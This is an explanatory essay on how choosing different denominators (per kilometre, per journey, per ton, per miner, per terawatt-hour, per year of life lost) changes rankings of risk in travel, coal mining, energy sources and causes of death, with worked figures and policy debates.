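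Driving the length of an average flight, 1,157 km, was 65 times as risky as flying it. The two researchers calculated that the risks would have been equal only if attacks on the scale of September 11 had happened about once a month for ten years.

The factor of 65 applies only at that distance. Over 500 km, the same figures make driving 28 times as risky. Comparisons per mile give a single ratio for all distances. *Flying Is by Far the Safest Form of Transport* (2018), from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives US death rates for 2000 to 2009 of 0.07 per billion passenger miles for planes and 7.3 for cars, a ratio of about 100. That ratio is a fair summary of all the miles Americans travelled, but it exaggerates the advantage of flying on a short trip and understates it on a long one.

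### Newer figures for flying

Flying has become much safer since these studies. MIT's *Study* (2024), the university's account of research by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, gives a worldwide risk of 1 death per 13.7 million passenger boardings for 2018 to 2022, compared with 1 per 350,000 for 1968 to 1977. This measure is deaths divided by boardings, not the Q-statistic, and it includes deliberate attacks, which Barnett left out in 2007.

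The risk of flying varies widely between countries. In the two safer of the study's three groups of countries, it was about 1 death per 80 million boardings, or 12.5 per billion, which is about a third of Elliott's figure of 36 deaths per billion car trips in Britain. In those countries, flying now appears to be safer than driving per journey as well as per kilometre, even if the journey involves two flights. For the world as a whole, with 73 deaths per billion boardings, a flight still looks about twice as dangerous as a British car trip.

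Whether flying looks safer in 2025 than in 2024 depends on whether the numerator is fatal accidents or deaths. In July 2026 ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported that the rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights had fallen by 60 percent in a year, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78 because one accident killed 260 people.

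IATA (2026) also publishes fatality risk, which, like the Q-statistic, weights each accident by the share of people aboard who died. It nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, while the rate of all accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32. IATA counted eight fatal accidents, up from seven, whereas ICAO counted four, down from ten. The counts probably differ partly because IATA includes some flights outside scheduled services.

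A rough repeat of Barnett's test, using annual figures for 2016 to 2025 from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), gives a correlation of only about 0.14 between the accident rate and fatality risk. Ten years is a short series, but the result agrees with Barnett's view that the number of accidents is a poor guide to a passenger's risk of death.

### Which question each denominator answers

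Deaths per kilometre are useful for comparing ways to travel a fixed distance, and the mathematics magazine Plus recommends the measure for this purpose. It works well for comparing a car with a motorcycle, because both risks grow roughly in proportion to distance. To compare driving with flying, a traveller should multiply the road risk per kilometre by the length of the drive and the air risk per flight by the number of flights, then compare the totals.

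The totals should also cover the whole trip. ETSC gives the example of a 10 km commute, with 8 km by bus and 2 km on foot. The bus is ten times safer than a car per kilometre, but the walking makes the whole commute about twice as dangerous as driving. These figures cover only the traveller's own risk of death. ETSC adds that taking the bus or train is safer for the community as a whole, because a car driver injures more people outside the vehicle.

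Deaths per hour are useful for comparing ways to spend a fixed amount of time, and for comparing an activity's risk with the ordinary risk of dying. In IEEE Spectrum's *Keep On Flying*, Vaclav Smil puts the risk on large jets in 2013 at 1 in 100 million per hour. The average person in a rich country has about a 1 in a million chance of dying in any given hour, so an hour in the air added about 1 percent. But Smil's figure spreads the danger of takeoff and landing evenly over the flight. A pilot who makes four one-hour flights in a day takes nearly four times the risk of one who makes a single four-hour flight, although the hourly figure gives both the same risk. A per-hour measure makes more sense for equipment that can fail at any point in a flight, and aircraft certification rules limit catastrophic failures per flight-hour.

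Deaths per boarding are useful to a passenger who wants to know the chance of dying on a particular flight. Deaths per journey are less useful for choosing between a plane and a car, because the average flight and the average car trip go to different places. They are more useful when the destination is also undecided, such as when a family is choosing between a beach a short drive away and one a flight away.

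## Deaths per unit of output in coal mining and electricity

For industries that make a product, death rates can be calculated per unit of output, as well as per worker or per hour worked. Whether US coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on whether deaths are measured per ton or per worker.

### Coal mining from 1950 to 1970

Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson used this example in their 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis*. In Slovic's retelling, accidental deaths per ton of coal mined fell sharply over those twenty years, but accidental deaths per employee rose slightly.

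Official statistics can be used to reconstruct the figures and extend them to the present. In the table below, the numbers of deaths and miners come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* by MSHA, the US mine safety agency. Output comes from the *Annual Coal Report 2023* (2024) by EIA, the US energy statistics agency, except for the 2024 figure, which is from the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends 1980-2024* (2025). Tons are US short tons (about 907 kg).

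| Year | Deaths | Miners | Million tons | Deaths per million tons | Deaths per 1,000 miners | Tons per miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 643 | 483,239 | 560 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1,160 |
| 1970 | 260 | 144,480 | 613 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 4,240 |
| 1980 | 133 | 253,007 | 830 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 3,280 |
| 1999 | 35 | 114,489 | 1,100 | 0.032 | 0.31 | 9,610 |
| 2024 | 10 | 66,794 | 513 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 7,670 |

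From 1950 to 1970, deaths per ton fell by 63 percent while deaths per miner rose by 35 percent. The two rates differ by a factor of output per worker:

deaths per worker = (deaths per ton) × (tons per worker).

In 1970, coal mining had 0.424 deaths per million tons and produced 4,240 tons per miner, which works out to 1.8 deaths per thousand miners. Deaths per ton had fallen to 0.37 times their 1950 level, but output per miner had risen to 3.66 times its 1950 level, so deaths per miner had risen by about 35 percent (0.37 × 3.66 = 1.35). If output per miner had risen by a factor of only 2.5, deaths per miner would have fallen by about 8 percent.

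In *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, Laird attributes the jump in output per miner to new technology that allowed mines to keep up production with far fewer workers. About 339,000 mining jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1970.

By the same identity, changing the denominator can reverse a ranking within a single period. *Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1969* (Moyer and McNair, 1973) lists separate death rates for Pennsylvania's anthracite mines and for mines producing bituminous coal, which is softer and much more common. From 1961 to 1965, anthracite mines averaged 1.61 deaths per thousand workers, slightly fewer than the 1.75 in bituminous mines. But anthracite mines had 1.28 deaths per million tons, compared with 0.55 in bituminous mines, because an anthracite miner produced only about 40 percent as much coal as a bituminous miner.

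### How much depends on the choice of years

The fall in deaths per ton depends much less on the choice of years than the rise in deaths per miner does. If the comparison starts in 1951 and ends in 1969, deaths per miner fall by 15 percent instead of rising by 35 percent. The rate varies widely from year to year because one explosion can kill dozens of people. In 1968, two disasters killed 87 miners and the rate reached 2.31 deaths per thousand miners. In 1969, there were no major disasters and the rate was 1.52.

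Moyer and McNair's five-year averages are steadier. A miner's yearly risk of death was almost the same in 1961–1965 (1.74 deaths per thousand miners) as in 1946–1950 (1.79), though it dipped in between. Deaths per million tons fell from 1.47 to 0.58 over the same period.

Part of the rise between 1950 and 1970 also came from a longer working year. Moyer and McNair adjust for this by counting deaths per thousand "300-day workers", which gives 2.11 for 1950. *Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1970* (Moyer, 1973) gives an average of 227 active mine days for 1970, which makes the equivalent rate about 2.38. The adjusted rise is 13 percent, closer to Slovic's "marginally riskier".

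Long before Crouch and Wilson's book, Silverman (1927) accused statisticians of using deaths per ton instead of deaths per thousand full-time workers to cover up the slaughter in American mines. He made the charge in a labour magazine article, *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*. The motive is hard to check, but the two measures did show different trends. Between 1911 to 1915 and 1926 to 1930, deaths per million tons fell by 21 percent, from 4.76 to 3.75, while deaths per thousand 300-day workers fell only from 4.65 to 4.61.

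### Coal mining since 1970

Deaths per miner and deaths per ton of coal have both fallen greatly since 1970, but at different speeds. In the 1970s, deaths per miner fell faster than deaths per ton (71 percent compared with 62 percent) because each miner was producing less coal. *Focus on Mining*, a chapter from the US institute for occupational safety research, notes that the death rate per worker rose in the decade before the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 and fell after it. From 1980 to 1999, output per miner nearly tripled, and deaths per ton fell by 80 percent while deaths per miner fell by 42 percent.

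The two rates diverged again between 2021 and 2024, in the opposite direction from the 1950s and 1960s. Deaths per miner fell by 16 percent, while deaths per ton rose by 2 percent. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Mining* (2025) shows that output per coal worker fell by 21 percent over those years. But deaths fell only from 11 to 10, and one fewer death in 2024 would have made both rates fall.

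The count of miners is uncertain. MSHA lists 68,631 for 2023, while EIA reports an average of 45,476 employees at coal mines. Contractors probably account for most of the difference. Dividing the same nine deaths by the smaller count gives a rate about 50 percent higher, but it would be wrong to use that rate if some of the dead were contractors.

Safety measures can change deaths per worker and output per worker at the same time. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied US mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year, deaths per hour worked fell by 80 percent and less severe accidents by 18 percent, but output per hour also fell by 11 percent. They propose that a nearby disaster makes future accidents more costly to a mine, so the mine shifts labour from digging coal to safety.

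Dividing by tons makes the improvement look smaller. Less-severe accidents per ton fell by only about 8 percent (0.82/0.89 = 0.92), which is less than half of the improvement in the miners' hourly risk.

### The planner and the miner

In 1970, the United States mined 613 million tons of coal, and 260 people died mining it. At the 1950 rate of deaths per ton, about 700 would have died. Deaths per ton is the right measure for a planner who must obtain a fixed amount of coal, because multiplying it by the tonnage gives the number of deaths to expect.

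A miner's chance of dying in an accident during a year of work rose from 1 in 752 in 1950 to 1 in 556 in 1970, even though deaths per ton of coal fell. The work did not become safer for those who kept their jobs underground, but hundreds of thousands of former miners no longer faced the danger.

Crouch and Wilson made a similar distinction. In a passage that Laird quotes, they call deaths per million tons "the more appropriate measure" from a national point of view, and say that a labour leader may find deaths per thousand employees more relevant. They recommend that analysts present both measures and let the decision-maker choose.

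Laird objects that this wording presents total deaths as a public concern and the distribution of risk as special-interest pleading. Laird also doubts that analysts will think of every relevant way to present the data. The first objection seems right to me about the labels, because a nation can care how much danger it asks each miner to accept.

 

Both measures also leave out most of the deaths coal mining causes. According to Legal Planet's *Killer Coal* (2015), black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, caused or contributed to the deaths of more than 75,000 US miners after 1968. MSHA counts about 3,900 accident deaths from 1968 to 2014. If a mine increased its output per worker with methods that raised more dust, its accident deaths per ton could fall while more of its miners died of black lung.

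### From tons of coal to units of electricity

Analysts cannot use deaths per ton to compare coal with wind or uranium. Since all three can generate electricity, they use deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) instead. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or about six weeks of output from a large power station.

*Wind Power is More Dangerous than Coal or Oil*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, counts 10 deaths in the US wind industry and 176 in coal mining from 2003 to 2008. It argues for dividing deaths by electricity generated, because wind generated much less than coal. Coal plants generated roughly 12,000 TWh in those six years, and wind farms about 160 TWh. That gives about 0.015 deaths per TWh for coal and 0.06 for wind, so wind looks four times as deadly.

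The result depends on counting only accidents at work. *Relative Danger of Energy Sources*, an undated web page, cites an estimate that black lung contributes to about 900 deaths a year among US miners. Adding those deaths raises coal's rate to about 0.46 per TWh, more than seven times the rate for wind. Many of these miners breathed the dust decades earlier, so the deaths only roughly match the electricity they are divided by, but even a large error would not change the ranking. The new rate still excludes deaths among people who breathe smoke from power stations.

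### Inhaber's ranking

The best-known dispute over what to include began in 1978, when Herbert Inhaber published a comparison of energy sources for Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board. He measured working days lost per unit of energy, counting each death as 6,000 days. Natural gas ranked safest, followed by nuclear power. Coal and oil ranked worst, and wind and several kinds of solar power were much closer to them than to nuclear.

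Inhaber added up the risks of every stage, including mining the raw materials, making steel, glass and concrete, and building the plant. Sunlight and wind are dilute, so collecting them took a lot of material and labour for each unit of energy. Inhaber's totals for wind and solar also included the risks of the backup power they would need in calm or dark weather.

John Holdren and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a long critique in 1979. They accused Inhaber of counting some labour twice, misreading sources, making arithmetic mistakes and treating technologies inconsistently. They also objected to how he attributed the dangers of conventional fuels used for backup to renewable sources.

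Counting materials and construction is reasonable, and later studies do it too. Backup matters more to the result. Suppose that wind causes 0.04 deaths per TWh and coal 24.6, which are modern estimates. If coal supplies a fifth of the electricity from a combined system, the system causes

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 24.6 = 4.95 deaths per TWh.

Nearly all of those deaths come from coal. With gas as the backup, at 2.8 deaths per TWh, the total would be about 0.6. The figure for the whole system is useful for planning a grid but misleading as a measure of the danger of wind turbines.

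In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adapted Inhaber's results for a chart of deaths from different energy systems. The appendix containing the chart opens with a warning that most published risk comparisons "have been developed to make a particular point".

### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Our World in Data, a research publisher, has compiled widely used estimates of deaths per unit of electricity. Its figures for fossil fuels come from a 2007 study of European electricity by Markandya and Wilkinson, which counts deaths from accidents and air pollution separately.

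| Source | Deaths per TWh | Accidents only |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 0.12 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 0.03 |
| Biomass | 4.6 | no figure |
| Gas | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The choice to count deaths from air pollution makes the largest difference. If they are excluded, coal's death rate falls by a factor of about 200, hydropower becomes the most dangerous source, and gas looks safer than wind. Excluding them is hard to justify if the aim is to estimate how many people a source kills, though counting these deaths equally ignores how many years of life each person loses.

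Pollution deaths are also much less certain than accident deaths, because researchers infer them from statistical differences between more and less polluted places. At 30 deaths per TWh, a single large coal plant would cause more than 250 deaths a year, but nobody would notice them without statistics. If 20 million people live downwind and 1 percent of them die each year, 250 extra deaths would raise the total of 200,000 by about an eighth of a percent. A critic at nuceng.ca, a nuclear engineering website, finds the 250 deaths hard to believe, but has a stronger objection, which is that researchers may not have fully separated pollution from other causes of death. Even so, the estimate for coal would have to be hundreds of times too high for coal's death rate to match that of wind or nuclear power.

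How rare disasters are counted matters most for hydropower and nuclear power. Nearly all of hydropower's 1.3 deaths per TWh come from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed an estimated 171,000 people. Leaving it out reduces the rate to about 0.04, the same as for wind. Counting only the roughly 26,000 people who drowned, and not those who died from the disease and famine that followed, gives a rate of about 0.2. Arguably, only some of the deaths should be assigned to electricity, since the dam's main purpose was flood control.

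The nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, most of the latter due to the stress of evacuation, over roughly 97,000 TWh of electricity. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely because they depend on assumptions about how many cancers small doses of radiation cause. With the 4,000 eventual deaths that a United Nations group projected in 2005 among the most exposed people, the nuclear rate would be about 0.07 deaths per TWh. With a later projection of 16,000 deaths across Europe, it would be about 0.19, which is several times the rate for wind but less than a tenth of that for gas.

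The ranking also depends on which stages of the fuel cycle are counted. The nuclear rate of 0.03 covers only the two major accidents. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated about 0.07 more from routine activities, including uranium mining and normal operation. Adding this would move nuclear power's rate from just below wind's to well above it.

Coal's figure also depends on which country's mines are counted. *Relative Danger of Energy Sources* gives Ukraine's rate as 7 accident deaths per million tonnes. A million tonnes of coal generates a little over 2 TWh, so mining accidents alone would add about 3 deaths per TWh, more than the whole figure for gas. At the 2024 US rate, they would add about 0.01.

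### Deaths per year

An energy source can cause few deaths in total because few people use it. In that comparison, Ukraine had the highest death rate per tonne of coal, but China had the most deaths, averaging over 6,000 a year, because it mined far more.

Oil and gas also change order when the measure is total deaths instead of deaths per TWh. Oil causes about 6.6 times as many deaths per TWh as gas. But if the world generates roughly 750 TWh a year from oil and 6,500 TWh from gas, these rates imply about 14,000 deaths a year from oil and 18,000 from gas. Oil has the lower total as long as it generates less than about 15 percent as much electricity as gas.

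The yearly totals help a health ministry estimate the burden from each fuel. They would mislead someone deciding which fuel to burn in a new power station, because gas causes more deaths than oil overall but about 16 fewer per TWh.

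## Counting deaths or counting lost years of life

Coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all of them from air pollution, which mostly hastens the deaths of older people. Mining accidents usually kill people of working age. Adding the two together treats the death of a miner at 35 and the death of a heart patient at 85 as equal harm. The alternative is to count the years of life each person loses.

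Analysts calculate the years of life lost to a hazard by assigning each death a number of years and adding them up. Mazzuco and co-authors (2021) describe two ways of choosing that number. The OECD counts how many years before age 70 the person died. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project, uses the remaining life expectancy at the age of death, taken from one standard table for the whole world. Dividing the total by the whole population, including people unaffected by the hazard, gives the loss of life expectancy.

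Suppose we follow 1,000 people from birth until they have all died. Ten die in car crashes at 20, when they could have expected 60 more years, and 40 die of pneumonia at 80, when they could have expected 8 more.

| | Car crashes | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 40 |
| Years lost, by remaining life expectancy | 600 | 320 |
| Years lost, by years short of 70 | 500 | 0 |
| Loss of life expectancy per person | 219 days | 117 days |

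Pneumonia kills four times as many people as crashes, but each crash death loses 7.5 times as many years of life, so crashes take more years in total. Pneumonia would have to kill 75 of the 1,000 to take as many.

Using a fixed age is simple, but it excludes deaths above that age, and the choice of age is fairly arbitrary. The National Academies' *Measuring the Risks and Causes of Premature Death* (2015) mentions work that used 75, 80 and 86. A death at 78 counts as no lost years if the fixed age is 75, two if it is 80 and eight if it is 86.

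Calculating lost years from remaining life expectancy avoids a fixed cut-off age but ignores the health of the people who died. Rubo and Czuppon (2023), in *How should we speak about years of life lost (YLL) values?*, note that YLL figures usually do not estimate how long the dead would otherwise have lived. An 80-year-old with advanced heart failure probably had less time left than the average 80-year-old.

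### Calculating loss of life expectancy

With real populations, analysts calculate loss of life expectancy from a life table, which lists the risk of death at each age. Miller and Hurley (2006), in *Comparing estimated risks for air pollution with risks for other health effects*, work through one for men in England and Wales in 1999. At age 59, for example, there were 2,614 deaths among 260,202 men, a hazard rate (h) of about 0.01 per year. The chance of surviving the year is

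(2 − h) / (2 + h) = 0.99.

Multiplying these chances together from birth onwards gives the share of newborns who will reach each birthday, which is 88.9 percent for the 60th. Adding up the shares for every birthday gives a life expectancy of 75.05 years. To find how much a hazard shortens life expectancy, the analyst removes its contribution from the hazard rates, repeats the calculation and subtracts the original life expectancy from the new one.

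The table also shows why subtracting a person's age from 75 is the wrong way to calculate remaining life expectancy. Its figures imply that a man who had reached 80 could expect to live six or seven more years.

Miller and Hurley used this method to compare three hazards. For air pollution, they assumed that cutting fine particles by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly the amount that human activity produces, would lower death rates after age 30 by 6 percent.

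| Hazard removed | Days gained per newborn boy | Days gained per newborn girl | Million years gained by everyone alive in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 222 | 218 | 29.4 |
| Passive smoking | 88 | 62 | 9.4 |
| Road accidents | 81 | 30 | 3.4 |

For newborn boys, passive smoking is only slightly worse than road accidents. But among all males alive in 2005, removing passive smoking would gain 5.5 million years of life and removing road accidents 2.4 million, so passive smoking is more than twice as bad. The difference arises because road accidents kill many young men, and most of the men alive in 2005 had already survived those ages, while newborn boys have yet to reach them.

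The ranking for newborn boys is also uncertain. The estimate for passive smoking assumes that other people's smoke harms smokers as much as it harms non-smokers, which Miller and Hurley say may be unrealistic. If it harms smokers less, road accidents could easily rank first.

### Cars and pneumonia in the 1970s

Cohen and Lee's *Catalog of risks* (1979) estimated how much dozens of hazards reduce life expectancy. According to their figures, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association reprinted in 1988, motor vehicle accidents reduced the average American's life expectancy by 207 days, while pneumonia and influenza reduced it by 141.

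Pneumonia and influenza killed more people than motor vehicle accidents did. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Final Mortality Statistics, 1977* (1979) gives 51,193 deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 1977 and 49,510 from motor vehicle accidents. In 1976, when there was an influenza epidemic, the gap was much larger, at 61,866 to 47,038. Cohen and Lee's data may come from slightly different years, but the ranking by deaths seems to be the reverse of their ranking by days lost.

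The table below sets their estimates beside the death rates for 1977.

| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 people, 1977 | Days of life expectancy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 332.3 | 2,100 |
| Cancer | 178.7 | 980 |
| Stroke | 84.1 | 520 |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 23.7 | 141 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 22.9 | 207 |
| Diabetes | 15.2 | 95 |
| Suicide | 13.3 | 95 |
| Homicide | 9.2 | 90 |

Car accidents and pneumonia are the only pair whose order changes when lost life is counted instead of deaths, because most of the other death rates are too far apart for the victims' ages to change the ranking. However, diabetes killed 65 percent more people than homicide but accounted for only 6 percent more lost days of life.

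Adjusting death rates for age has a similar effect. The National Center for Health Statistics also published the rates that the United States would have had in 1977 with the age mix of its 1940 population, which had proportionally fewer old people. The adjusted rates were 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people for pneumonia and influenza and 22.4 for motor vehicles. These rates still count deaths rather than lost years, but they give less weight to deaths at the ages when pneumonia usually kills.

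### The leading causes of death today

Ischaemic heart disease (caused by narrowed arteries) and stroke cause the most deaths worldwide. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* also lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and lower respiratory infections among the leading causes. The top ten causes accounted for 33 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023.

The order is different for years of life lost. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, which gives the Global Burden of Disease estimates up to 2023, also puts heart disease and stroke first by deaths. But according to *Global mortality patterns shift as COVID-19 recedes*, a summary on the website HealthManagement, the leading source of lost years for most of the period was neonatal disorders, such as complications of premature birth, which kill babies in their first weeks. This was true even though their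 age-adjusted rate of lost years had fallen substantially.

With a reference age of 86, a newborn who dies loses 86 years of life. If the average person who dies of a stroke loses 12 years, one newborn's death counts as much as about seven deaths from stroke.

### Why nobody can count the deaths from air pollution

Air pollution raises the risk of heart disease and other illnesses that also kill people who breathe clean air, so researchers have to infer its death toll from differences in death rates between places. If R is the ratio of the rate in a more polluted place to the rate in a less polluted one, the usual formula for the share of deaths to attribute to pollution is

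(R − 1) / R.

With a ratio of 1.06, the share is 5.7 percent, which would be about 28,300 deaths in a country with 500,000 deaths a year. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland showed in the 1980s that this formula can overestimate or underestimate the number of people whose lives pollution shortened.

Suppose that without pollution ten people would die at ages 70, 71, 72 and so on up to 79, and that with pollution they die at 69, 70, 71 and so on up to 78. Pollution may have taken one year from each of them, or it may have killed one person at 69 who would have lived to 79 and had no effect on the other nine. The ages at death are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether pollution shortened ten lives or one. But the total loss is ten years either way, an average of one year per person.

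A perfect randomised trial could show how long people live on average with and without pollution, but not when a particular person who breathed polluted air would have died without it.

*The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* defines two fractions that epidemiologists distinguish. The excess fraction covers only cases that would not have happened during the study period without the exposure. The etiologic fraction also includes cases that the exposure caused to happen earlier but that would have happened later in the same period anyway. If a study of the ten people ends when they would reach 75, six have died with pollution and five would have died without it. That is one excess death, so the excess fraction is 1 in 6. The etiologic fraction is also 1 in 6 if pollution harmed only one person, but it is 6 in 6 if pollution shortened everyone's life by a year.

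*Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues, 2020) gives limits for how wrong the usual formula can be. If pollution causes the difference in death rates, the share of deaths it brings forward could be as low as 1/e (about 0.37) times the formula's result or as high as 100 percent of all deaths. In the country with 500,000 deaths, where the formula gives 28,300, the true number could be anywhere from about 10,400 to all 500,000.

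The total years of life lost can still be estimated, but Hammitt and colleagues say it cannot be broken down by age or cause of death. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* shows the difficulty with a life table for 100,000 American men who had survived to at least 30. In one version, the exposure either leaves the time of a death unchanged or brings it forward by five years. In another, it also brings some deaths forward by ten years. Both versions produce the same ages at death and the same total loss, but they spread the lost years differently.

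### Postponed deaths

Death counts are also problematic for predicting the benefit of cleaner air. Rabl and co-authors (2011) point out that a person can go to hospital several times or never, but everybody dies exactly once. Pollution changes when people die without changing how many eventually die.

Miller and Hurley calculated what would happen if all death rates in England and Wales fell permanently by 1 percent from 2005. There would be about 5,000 fewer deaths in the first year. That reduction would shrink quickly, and after 2047 there would be more deaths each year than without the improvement, because more people would have survived to old age. Counting deaths in 2050 would therefore make the improvement look harmful, but the number of years of life gained annually would rise at first and then level off.

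For this reason, *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* (Brunekreef, Miller and Hurley, 2007) recommends estimating the effect on life expectancy. Death counts are easier to defend for short episodes, such as a few days of smog, because researchers can see how many more people die than usual. But they can't tell from the count whether the victims lost two weeks or ten years of life.

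Researchers who publish counts of attributable deaths accept much of this. In *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) replied to Peter Morfeld and Thomas Erren, who had criticised their use of such a count for Europe. They call the usual calculation "reasonable albeit ambiguous", prefer years of life lost, and say they never meant the figures to refer to identifiable people. Several of them had worked on a 2010 report by a British government committee, which concluded that the burden is probably spread across many more people than the number of deaths the formula gives.

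Morfeld went further in a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *Be careful when estimating years of life lost* (2020). He argued that most work on the global burden of disease is scientifically unjustified because it breaks down the lost years from an exposure by age and disease. Gelman replied that the problem is the estimates, and that years of healthy life are still a good unit. The two positions are compatible. Morfeld's objection concerns exposures such as air pollution and does not apply to the comparison of cars with pneumonia, which starts from the causes that doctors recorded.

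The objection also does little to change coal's rank among energy sources. If pollution causes the difference in death rates, and the number of people it affects is at the lower limit, coal's rate falls from 24.6 to about 9 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is still more than 200 times the rate for wind.

### Whether a young person's death should count for more

Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to the deaths of young people, while counting deaths weights every death equally. Slovic points out that even equal weighting is a value judgement. Neither measure accounts for the difference between a sudden death in an accident and one that follows a long and painful disease.

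Regulators face this choice when they put a monetary value on safety. The usual method starts with what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Economists divide that amount by the change in risk to get the "value per statistical life", as *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* explains. If people would pay $370 each to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value is $3.7 million.

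In an alternative analysis of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power stations, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each life saved at $3.7 million, but reduced this by 37 percent, to $2.3 million, for people over 70. The reduction came from a British survey about road safety, and it mattered a great deal because most of the people the plan would protect were old. Critics called it the "senior death discount". After protests in the spring of 2003, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use the discount in its decisions, and the White House budget office told agencies to stop applying it.

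The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a shift to life-years the following year in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay*. He argues mainly that a programme that saves young people produces more welfare than one that saves the same number of old people, because the young have more life ahead of them. He denies that favouring the young is unfair discrimination by age. Every old person was once young, so a rule that favours the young, unlike one that favours a particular race, can benefit everyone at some stage of life.

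Sunstein also argues that the charge of discrimination can be made against valuing all lives equally, because doing so puts a lower value on each remaining year of a younger person's life. Suppose that a 40-year-old has 40 years left and a 75-year-old has 10. If each life is worth $3.7 million, each year is worth $92,500 for the younger person and $370,000 for the older one. Even with the disputed discount, the older person's year would be worth $230,000, about two and a half times as much as the younger person's. Valuing every year equally would have required a 75 percent discount.

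One reply is that people, not years, deserve equal protection. The philosopher John Harris argued in *The Value of Life* (1985) that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, however long it turns out to be. This is a good reason not to treat an old person's death as trivial. It is harder to accept when the differences in remaining life are extreme, since it would make postponing 100 deaths by a week as valuable as saving 100 children.

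Sunstein's argument about whole lives works for people who live under the same rule from childhood, but not for people who are already 75 when a government adopts it. They get less protection in old age and never had the extra protection when they were young.

Another objection to counting life-years is that it can penalise people who are already worse off. In the United States in 1977, life expectancy at birth was 77.1 years for females and 69.3 for males, and 73.8 years for white people and 68.8 for people of all other races. If analysts used each group's own life expectancy, the death of a white newborn would count for five more years than the death of a newborn of another race. Using one standard table for everybody, as the Global Burden of Disease study does, removes that difference while still giving more weight to deaths of young people. It also makes the figures less accurate estimates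 of how long people would have lived.

Willingness to pay doesn't settle the matter. According to *Pandemic risk*, younger people generally value reducing their risk of death more than older people do, but so do people with higher incomes, and few governments would want to protect the rich more for that reason. People may also want taxes spent differently from their own money. A commenter on Gelman's post suggests that a 90-year-old with one year left might well spend $100,000 of his own money to keep it, but thinks voters would still rather spend that much public money on repairing a one-year-old's heart than on an operation for a 92-year-old.

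In its September 2003 guidance, the budget office suggested that agencies consider reporting both lives and life-years, and advised them to use a larger value per life-year for older people.

### A small loss for everyone or a large loss for a few

An average loss of life expectancy can give a misleading picture of what happens to individuals. In the invented population of 1,000, car crashes shortened lives by an average of 219 days, but ten people lost 60 years each and the other 990 lost nothing. A pollutant that shortened every life by 219 days would cause the same average loss.

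The smallest loss of life expectancy in Cohen and Lee's list is 0.02 days, for reactor accidents if all US electricity were nuclear. That estimate came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of nuclear power, put the loss at 2 days. The lower figure is about half an hour per person, or roughly one microlife (thirty minutes of adult life expectancy). Across 220 million people, it adds up to about 12,000 years, which could mean that 400 people lose 30 years each.

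Hammitt and colleagues argue that the average is enough for putting an economic value on a change in risk, as long as nobody can identify who faces more of the risk. Otherwise, the value can depend on how the risk is distributed. If the 400 people would all come from a few towns beside reactors, the national average would understate the risk to residents of those towns.

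## Micromorts and microlives

Everyday risks of death are often so small that comparing them involves decimals such as 0.00001 and 0.0000003. Two units make these numbers easier to handle. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a microlife is thirty minutes of adult life expectancy. Because micromorts count deaths and microlives count lost time, they can rank the same hazards differently, as happened with car crashes and pneumonia.

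### Wilson's list

In 1979 the physicist Richard Wilson, later Crouch's co-author on coal mining, published a list of activities that each add a one-in-a-million risk of death. The Chemical Manufacturers Association reprinted it in its 1988 manual. It includes:

| Activity | Cause of death |
|---|---|
| Smoking 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer, heart disease |
| Spending 3 hours in a coal mine | Accident |
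| Spending 1 hour in a coal mine | Black lung disease |
| Canoeing for 6 minutes | Accident |
| Cycling 10 miles | Accident |
| Driving 300 miles | Accident |
| Flying 1,000 miles in a jet | Accident |
| Flying 6,000 miles in a jet | Cancer from cosmic radiation |
| Eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer |
| Living 50 years within 5 miles of a nuclear power plant | Cancer from radiation |

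Wilson compared the amounts of different activities that carry the same risk, so a larger amount means a safer activity. Cycling is 30 times as dangerous as driving per mile, and canoeing is 30 times as dangerous per hour as working in a coal mine, counting only accidents. Over a year, though, a miner who works 2,000 hours accumulates more micromorts from accidents (667) than someone who canoes for ten hours (100).

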